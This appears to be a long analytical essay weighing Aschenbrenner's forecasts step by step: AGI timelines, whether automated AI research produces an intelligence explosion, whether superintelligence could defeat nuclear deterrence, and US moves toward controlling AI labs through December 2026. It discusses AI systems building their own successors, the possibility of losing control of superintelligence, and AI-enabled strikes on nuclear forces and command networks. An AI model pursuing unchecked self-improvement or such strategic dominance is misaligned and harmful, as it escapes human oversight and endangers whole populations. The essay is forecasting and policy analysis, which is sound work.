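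The evidence for continued improvement is good. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, and it has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope equivalent to about 15 points per OOM. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, growth of 1.1 OOMs a year should add about 16 points a year. Epoch AI reports a gain of 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. The shortage of training text that worried Aschenbrenner has not stalled progress so far. The slope may be too steep, though, because compute and algorithms improved over the same years, and a line fitted to compute alone may include some of the gains from algorithms.

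No score on the index marks the point at which a system could replace a researcher. Aschenbrenner used an analogy between models and schoolchildren instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to a researcher's work, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The time horizon of frontier models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023.

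Tadepalli converts this horizon into a share of research work. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, then estimates how working hours are distributed across task lengths. Among the 96 METR tasks that people had been timed completing, those longer than four hours accounted for 74% of the hours. Under the curve he fits, each doubling of the horizon beyond four hours automates about 60% of the remaining work, so a 16-hour horizon covers about 88% of the hours and a 64-hour horizon about 98%.

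A few more doublings may not be enough for AGI, because the essay's AGI has to do the whole job. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, and the longest task in Tadepalli's sample took a person 18.5 hours, so any estimate for longer tasks is extrapolation. METR's tasks also have a clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context, unlike much of a researcher's work. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon still needs someone to catch its failures.

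Tests closer to real research give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, documents released with developers' 2026 models show that the models outperform people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but usually fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic compared its Claude models' choices with its researchers' choices at decision points in real projects. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

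Anthropic has also divided its model development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far Claude has automated each. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that the company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks lie behind them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in the year, states that no system can yet design and build its own successor and that such a system is "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions expect.

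### Forecasts of AGI and what they define

The forecasts use several definitions. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI research to be almost fully automated within a few years. The table compares these with the essay and with the forecast discussed earlier, which used a chain of conditional probabilities to reach less than 1% by 2043.

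| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A system can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI research is close to fully automated | Within a few years |
| Clark, 2026 | A system could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* | Transformative AGI, including a large expansion of chip production | Under 1% by 2043 |

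Some of the gap between 60% and 1% is real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from different definitions. A system that can do AI research on the chips that exist today meets the essay's definition but not one that requires many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable once AI systems can match human researchers at the same cost, but note that laboratories might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption. The probability that AI *could* do the research should therefore be higher than the probability that it *does*.

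Any system that can do all remote work can also do AI research, so the broad kind of AGI can't be more likely by a given date than the essay's kind. A low forecast for the broad kind is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the essay's step, and it doesn't show that the step is unlikely.

Using a probability for the wrong definition of AGI also causes errors in the next step of the chain. Suppose that in 50 of 100 possible futures AI can do AI research by 2030, which meets the essay's definition, and that in 20 of those 50 it can also do all remote work, which meets a broader one. Suppose an intelligence explosion follows in 20 of the 50, including 14 of the 20 with the broader systems. The probability of an explosion is then 20/50, or 0.4, given the essay's AGI, and 14/20, or 0.7, given broad AGI. The joint probability of the essay's AGI and an explosion is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A reader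 who multiplies a published 0.2 for broad AGI by 0.4 gets 0.08, and one who multiplies 0.5 by 0.7 gets 0.35. Neither result is the joint probability for either kind of AGI, because each mixes the two definitions.

Clark's definition is the closest to the essay's, and his 60% is a reasonable upper end for AGI by the end of 2028. He sees more than outsiders do, but his company has a commercial interest in people believing that AGI is near. There is no comparable figure for the lower end, but about 0.2 seems reasonable given the debugging failures, the unmeasured long tasks and the gap between doing 98% of a job and doing all of it. For the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's date, both figures should be lower, perhaps 0.1 and 0.35. These are judgements about AGI given compute growth of around 4 OOMs, and they would need adjusting for a different threshold.

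### When research speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion depends on a race between two effects. Better AI provides more research effort, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

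If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates without more chips or people if λ is greater than β, and continues but slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates when it is above 1.

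Researchers can estimate r from history. When efficiency improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

The essay's intelligence explosion does not require r to be above 1, because it begins with a tenfold jump in the pace of progress. The table shows how long the essay's 5 OOMs would take in this model, with and without that jump, if efficiency had been tripling every year and λ is 1.

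| Return to research (r) | Time for 5 OOMs after a tenfold jump | Time without the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 years | 61 years |
| 0.9 | 2 years | 21 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5 years |

With the jump and r at 0.9, 5 OOMs take two years, within Aschenbrenner's "at most a few years", even though progress slows throughout. Without the jump, progress at an r of 1.2 accelerates on its own, but the same 5 OOMs still take five years. Assessing this step therefore requires a view on the size of the jump as well as on r, and most of the research since 2024 has been about r.

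Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from March 2025, deals with both. It argues that once AI can do the whole job of AI research, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so that progress speeds up straight away. For what happens next it compares the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that r is probably above 1. Forethought's analysis is now history, in the sense that it predates nearly all the evidence from laboratories about what AI research agents can do. Its method survives in the later papers. Tadepalli sets its range beside other estimates:

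| Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (two estimates) | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 and 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought, several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Forethought's starts at exactly 1, and the other four include values both above and below 1.

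### Chips for experiments

The objection that Aschenbrenner takes most seriously, a shortage of chips for experiments, applies to all these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

How much a compute bottleneck matters depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, more of one input is worthless without more of the other. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity between research labour and research compute from AI companies' records in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When they counted all research compute, they got 2.58,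 which would remove the bottleneck. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at frontier scale, they got −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0 and would make the bottleneck absolute. The two estimates differ only in how they define an experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Optimists reply that experiments will come to need less compute too. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so automated researchers could run more tests on the same chips. This works if ideas tested on small models also hold for large ones. But if each generation of frontier models needs larger tests than the last, the efficiency gain disappears.

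Some evidence suggests that small tests are a poor guide to how algorithms perform at large scale. A study of language-model algorithms from 2012 to 2023 accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, and attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and only a factor of 2.6 to changes whose benefit does not. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stops growing, ability reaches a ceiling, however capable the automated researchers are. They also offer a milder explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up, and might find others if chips were scarce.

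The shortage of chips for experiments could shrink the tenfold jump, though Aschenbrenner has already made a large allowance for this. It also lowers the estimate of r, because experiment compute has grown faster than research staff. Tadepalli gets an r of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86. These are continuous growth rates, so tripling every year would be 1.10. If research effort included experiment compute, its growth rate would be about 1.15 and r would fall to 0.80.

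### Tadepalli's simulation

Forethought's model starts from the point when AI can do all AI research. In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks whether an explosion could build up while AI does only part of that research. His model treats research as a range of tasks that all have to get done, so progress has to come from both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip gets through on those tasks.

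An intelligence explosion requires both that chips get through more work and that AI can do a growing share of tasks. If chips get through more work but the share of tasks that AI can do grows too slowly, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If AI can do more tasks but the chips do no more work, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. The return to research must be above 1 on both counts, and the lower of the two returns sets the pace.

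His return for efficiency is the 1.07 already given. For capability, he multiplies the growth of METR's time horizon (1.93) by the share of that growth due to software (0.46) and by the slope of his task-length curve (1.31). He then divides by the growth of research staff, after adjusting for how easily AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others. The result is 3.45, far above the threshold. Finally, he draws all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence.

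| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The efficiency return is above 1 in 56% of draws, and the capability return is above 1 in 85%. Both are above 1 in 49% of draws, close to the 48% expected if they were independent, so the two conditions are nearly independent in the simulation. Tadepalli drew the inputs independently, and the two returns share only the growth of research staff.

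The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. No explosion happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while one happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The central value for this rate, 0.92 a year, depends on how he weighs four sources. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA (1.17 a year) and splits the rest among three measures of training efficiency (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The efficiency return would be 1.36 with the first source alone and 0.78 with the other three alone. The 49% therefore depends heavily on a choice of weights that no data could settle.

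Tadepalli states that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and there are other reasons not to use it in the chain. The model leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look more likely. It also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any person, except as a gain in efficiency, which may make an explosion look less likely. The model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so the simulation never reaches the point where AGI exists, which is the condition for the chain's probability. He writes that full automation would need a different model. He also defines an explosion as an acceleration that continues indefinitely without additional chips or people, whereas the essay's explosion can last a year or two and then fade.

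### What the laboratories can measure now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop in which better models speed up AI research is already self-sustaining. They assumed a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On their figures, the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

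Reports from Anthropic's staff give an estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave software engineers no clear benefit. One trial that year found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, which would have taken roughly a tenfold gain to meet.

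The fourfold figure is the staff's own impression, and the economists consider it very likely too high. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's count of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much its staff now rely on AI, but it also means that research effort may be growing much faster than the tripling in the calculation. If algorithms do not speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1.

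The 9% average since early 2025 can also hide an upward trend, because the benefit of each new model has probably been growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose". They do not think the evidence for any single bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. For the chain of forecasts, the result mainly shows that an intelligence explosion had not started by mid-2026. A feedback loop that is too weak to cause one while people do most of the research may be strong enough once AI does all of it.

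Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the pace of progress isn't enough to tell whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. He describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. Above 1, each gain in research ability produces a larger gain in the next generation of models. More money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing the number, so progress can be rapid below that threshold. A loop that has just crossed it can also look like ordinary growth. In his model, the time needed to build each new system also limits the speed of progress. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a new generation every three months, gains could multiply at most about fivefold in a year, however many researchers there were. He also shows that several laboratories, each below the threshold, can cross it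 together if they learn enough from one another, so estimates based on one company may miss an acceleration across the industry.

### How likely an explosion is, given AGI

The best-known survey on the subject is a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. Any explosion like the one in the essay would involve growth at least that fast, so for these forecasters 20% and 8% are ceilings on the joint probability of AGI and an explosion by 2029. Converting them to conditional probabilities requires dividing by the same person's probability of AGI by then. Dividing the experts' 20% by Clark's 60% gives a third, but it combines the beliefs of people who disagree about the probability of AGI. The forecasts are also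 more than a year old, and laboratories have reported most of the gains described above since then.

If AGI arrives as the essay describes, the estimates of r give no reason to move far from even odds on a self-sustaining acceleration. The shortage of chips for experiments lowers the probability, while the jump from a sudden supply of automated researchers raises it, because progress could be very fast for a year or two even with r slightly below 1. A probability between 0.3 and 0.7 is defensible for several OOMs of progress within a few years of AGI. The range should be lower, perhaps 0.15 to 0.5, for all 5 OOMs within a single year, which requires the tenfold jump and r of about 1 or more. Better figures for the efficiency of the leading laboratories' own models would narrow both ranges most, but the laboratories do not publish them.

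## The political steps from superintelligence to government control

Forecasters can extrapolate the technical steps from trends in training compute and time horizons, but they have no comparable trends for the last two steps. The case for a decisive military advantage consists of arguments about engineering and strategy, and the case for government control rests on a few historical comparisons and two and a half years of American politics.

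### Two kinds of military superiority

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the Gulf War to argue that a short lead in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. Its forces matched or outnumbered the coalition's and had ample time to dig in, and attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and gun sights, all of which Iraqi engineers could have understood.

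He also argues that if robot factories multiplied, the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader would win on volume as well as on technology.

The Gulf War comparison is limited, though, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue its rivals, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear deterrent still works. A strategic monopoly also overturns the nuclear balance. The Gulf War is evidence for subnuclear dominance, but this step requires a strategic monopoly, because a decisive military advantage must be enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. A reader could be nearly certain that superintelligence would bring subnuclear dominance and still doubt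 this step.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It also argues that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

So four conditions must be met. One country must keep its lead in AI for long enough, and must turn that lead into working weapons before it runs out. Those weapons must neutralise a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and other means of retaliation. The government that owns the weapons must be willing to use them, or at least able to make the threat believable.

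### Keeping the lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect the best systems to improve fastest in an intelligence explosion, so that any gap widens by itself. They also assume that the builders can control what they build; a state that loses control of its superintelligence has no advantage to use.

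*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an online technical assessment by Pimpale, puts the American lead over China at only about seven months. If the United States entered an intelligence explosion first and progressed at ten times the ordinary pace, it would make nearly six years of ordinary progress in that time. But China would enter its own explosion seven months later. The gap in ability would be widest while the United States was accelerating and would shrink once it slowed.

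Secrets also leak between laboratories. Pimpale suspects the leading ones are so close in capability largely because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them, and he expects this to stop once governments treat AI secrets as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner fears something worse, that Chinese spies could steal a copy of an automated researcher. China could then start its own intelligence explosion without training anything, and might run it with fewer precautions. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an essay from December 2026, thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained system). If it is, the American lead may be much shorter than seven months.

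A rival can block a would-be dominator without catching up completely. Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation and not a strong authority, that blocking is easier than dominating and so usually takes less time. Wu adds that a breakthrough takes years to turn into power. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and having the bomb did not give the United States control of the world.

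Whether one project gains a large lead also depends on how fast the intelligence explosion runs. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale contrasts a fast takeoff of hours to weeks with the months or years he expects from today's language models. In a slower takeoff, several projects could be accelerating at once, with none far ahead. The conditional probability in the chain assumes that an intelligence explosion has happened, which strengthens the case for a lead. But the explosion Aschenbrenner expects would last about a year, which is slow by Pimpale's standard.

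### From an AI lead to weapons in service

Even if a superintelligence designed new weapons, people would still have to build and test them, launch the satellites and train the crews. Pimpale lists this among the main criticisms of the idea of a "wonderweapon". Such a weapon may need physical experiments and large amounts of power, existing forces have to absorb it, and it may fail in its first real use. He notes that however capable the AI is, development will at some point be limited by how fast people can run the experiments.

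He estimates that a country would need two to five years from gaining a sufficient AI lead to being able to disarm a nuclear rival. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI systems that can do almost all routine office work and most programming but are not necessarily superintelligent. Superintelligence might be quicker, but part of the delay is construction. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that takes a middle position on the question, notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for building its planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, was three years. A rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished shield.

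If the leader is about seven months ahead and its weapons take two to five years to build, the follower would have its own superintelligence long before those weapons were ready. For Aschenbrenner's claim to hold, either the lead would have to grow to several years or the leader would need a weapon that takes almost no building. His candidates for such a weapon include hacking that could shut down an opponent's armed forces and limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders. He thinks that having the first superintelligent systems might be enough, even before they were widely deployed. Hacking is the most promising of these because software needs no factory, and much of the disagreement about this step is about how much hacking alone could do.

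### Submarines, launchers and missile defence

The fullest case for doubt comes from an interview by the research organisation 80,000 Hours with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. A state could remove that ability by destroying a rival's whole arsenal at once, cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles fired in retaliation.

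Submarines are the hardest target. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI system might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. Defenders can respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

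The attacker also has to find every submarine, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of locating each, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is about 60%. If one escaped and fired 200 warheads, a missile shield that stopped 95% of them would let ten through.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which are a better target for AI. Analysts have more satellite images and intercepted signals than they can review, and software that picks out launchers could shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. But the countermeasures are cheap. Defenders can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

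Pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime could address both problems. Most of a country's nuclear weapons are then in known places: silos, airfields, ports and the garrisons where the trucks are parked. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines on patrol. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could land in under ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a response. Missile defence would have to intercept any weapons that survived, and he thinks it is what makes the plan workable.

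Existing missile defences are not nearly good enough. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit, so they would stop about 24 warheads on average if each were aimed at a different one. Pimpale's plan needs thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. He thinks AI could cut costs enough to fit this within a superpower's ordinary defence budget.

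Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* explains part of the expense. An interceptor in orbit is usually over the wrong part of the planet, so a defender would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile as it climbs. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could handle about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer modern missiles that climb faster. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

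Stopping launch orders from getting through looks no easier. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres down. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for the commander to open if he concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as the Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker nuclear states losing ground to AI-equipped rivals might find such automation attractive. Adopting it would make a strike on their leaders less useful and an accidental war more likely.

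Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to matter here and the hardest to assess. Neither side knows what flaws the other's networks contain. An attacker also cannot rehearse, because an intrusion into nuclear command networks could look like the start of an attack. He expects a successful hack to give the attacker time, in which it would still have to hunt down the submarines and launchers.

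The optimists also have some historical support, since nuclear forces can become more vulnerable than their owners believe, at least for a while. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often able to follow Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow straits. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

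Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to survive because defenders respond to each new threat. Responding takes time, and Lalwani says a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Since the chain assumes an intelligence explosion, their scepticism applies somewhat less to it than to AI progress in general.

Whether a large American lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence may also depend on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes "probably not" for China, which has its own AI industry and could keep repairing its deterrent. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent would give it time that it could not use. Small nuclear states are weaker still. The chain requires an advantage over any rival, so China is the case that matters.

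### Willingness to use it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if there is also "plausible political will" to use it, reasoning that a weapon nobody would ever use would not determine the outcome.

The best historical example supports him. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and it knew that the Soviet Union would soon have its own. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower rejected the idea because it would kill so many people, and the opportunity passed.

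Precise weapons with small warheads might lower that barrier. Pimpale estimates that they could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The attacker would still have to accept the risk of losing a city or two, which an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might do more readily than a democracy at peace. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of all China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have no way to check the claim before acting.

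An attacker could instead reveal its capability and hope that the rival gives in. According to Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner favours a similar approach, in which the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that China could not win. Announcing the capability avoids a massacre, but the rival also learns what to defend against.

If a decisive military advantage means only the ability to defeat any rival, willingness is not a separate requirement. Even then, a government that won't risk losing a single city needs much better weapons before it has that ability.

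### Probability without a base rate

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in similar cases. No country has had superintelligence, so there are no similar cases. No nuclear power has disarmed another in about 80 years, but none of them had superintelligence, so that record is little evidence of what would happen if one did. The nearest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which is only one case.

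Forecasters also have no trend to extend, because no published measure tracks progress towards a decisive advantage in the way that time horizons track progress towards AI that can complete a research project. Many of the relevant facts, such as how well navies can track submarines, are classified. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what such an advantage would look like and how intelligent the AI would have to be. The analyses discussed above express their conclusions in words such as "seems likely", "plausible" and "probably not".

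The best available method is to estimate the requirements one at a time. The table gives estimates that a skeptical reader and a sympathetic reader of this evidence might make, for an advantage within about five years of an intelligence explosion. Each estimate assumes that the requirements in the rows above it are met.

| Requirement | Doubtful reader | Sympathetic reader |
|---|---|---|
| One country keeps its lead long enough | 0.4 | 0.8 |
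| It fields the new weapons in time | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| They defeat a rival's nuclear forces | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.45 |

These numbers are judgements, and the third row accounts for more of the difference than either of the others. Also requiring willingness, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, would lower the range from 0.03–0.45 to roughly 0.02–0.40. A deadline lowers it further. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and the weapons took two to five years, they would be ready between 2030 and 2033, so the sympathetic figure for the end of 2030 should be no more than about 0.2.

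The estimate should rise if the gap between the leading American and Chinese models widened to years, if a navy showed it could track quiet submarines continuously, or if interceptors became much cheaper. It should fall if investigators confirmed that China had copies of the leading American models. A rival that expected to lose might also attack the leader's data centres before the leader gained its advantage, which would also affect the earlier steps.

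### What would count as government control

Government control requires a political decision, so its probability depends on what officials believe, what they want and what they can get through Congress. Aschenbrenner's prediction in *Situational Awareness* covers arrangements from defence contracting to a joint venture, and he doesn't rule out literal nationalisation. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the plan as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history.

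If government control is defined loosely, an ordinary defence contract might count, and the prediction would be nearly certain to come true. A workable test is whether the government decides what the leading laboratories train, where they train it and who has access to the results. A consortium that took its priorities from the Pentagon would meet this test, but companies that sold the Pentagon a model and otherwise carried on as before would not.

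The strongest reason for a government takeover is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI labs. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Government control also has opponents in Washington. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or government ownership in the name of safety or jobs, and that AI is the latest example. The need for public money has also become a weaker reason for government control. The state had to pay for the atomic bomb because nobody else would, but private investors were funding AI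 in 2026. Aschenbrenner points out that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product at their peaks, which The New Atlantis translates into about $100 billion a year today. Private investors had committed roughly that much per year to Stargate, a data-centre project.

### The record to December 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not merged or nationalised any leading laboratory. Anthropic was instead selling shares to the public. Zvi noted the listing on 19 November in *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter. Day (2026), in the partisan polemic *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, puts the sale at $81.3 billion and calls it the largest on record.

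AI laboratories work with the armed forces. For example, Zvi's newsletter lists a new partnership between OpenAI and NATO. Such deals make a laboratory a supplier, but they do not let the customer decide what the laboratory trains.

Policy on chip exports had moved away from the essay's picture of a state uniting against China. Wiblin writes that there are probably majorities in both parties for "restoring and strengthening" controls on sales to China, which implies that the government had weakened them. Day reports that Washington filed a new rule on AI chips in November and justified it as a way of stopping China. The loosening may therefore have begun to reverse, though Day is a weak source.

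The most visible measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It commits the companies to monitoring their models for dangers such as hacking, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an outside auditor, and making an independent board committee responsible for the whole system (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. The government does not appoint the auditors or set a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

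Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft are two of the largest cloud providers, and any joint venture of the kind Aschenbrenner imagines would need them.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Aschenbrenner would have expected someone like an intelligence chief to get the job, but the force's mandate is modest. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, and it will also recommend better ways to respond to incidents under the government's existing powers. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from the announcement, its report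 would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Officials who believe that might want a national project, or they might want to leave the companies alone. Trump has so far favored leaving them alone.

Ackerman (2026) went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which argued for public ownership at the end of October. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) criticised Republicans for giving the federal government ownership stakes in private companies and wanting to extend the practice to AI. A stake could lead to control, but a passive shareholding would not meet the test above.

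The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress from 2027, with at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Wiblin's count. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so an AI law that Trump opposed would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), from 4 December, describes Democrats preparing to set limits on AI and a president who still encourages "self-policing". A law requiring audits or incident reports would be regulation, which Aschenbrenner thinks is too slow for an intelligence explosion. If such a law worked well enough to reassure officials, it would make a government takeover less likely.

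### Forecasts that have failed and forecasts that are not yet due

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have dates, and most of those dates had not passed.

| Forecast in the essay | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The mood in Washington turns sombre | Around 2026/27 | Broadly happened |
| AI gives a first terrifying demonstration | Before the project | Arguably happened |
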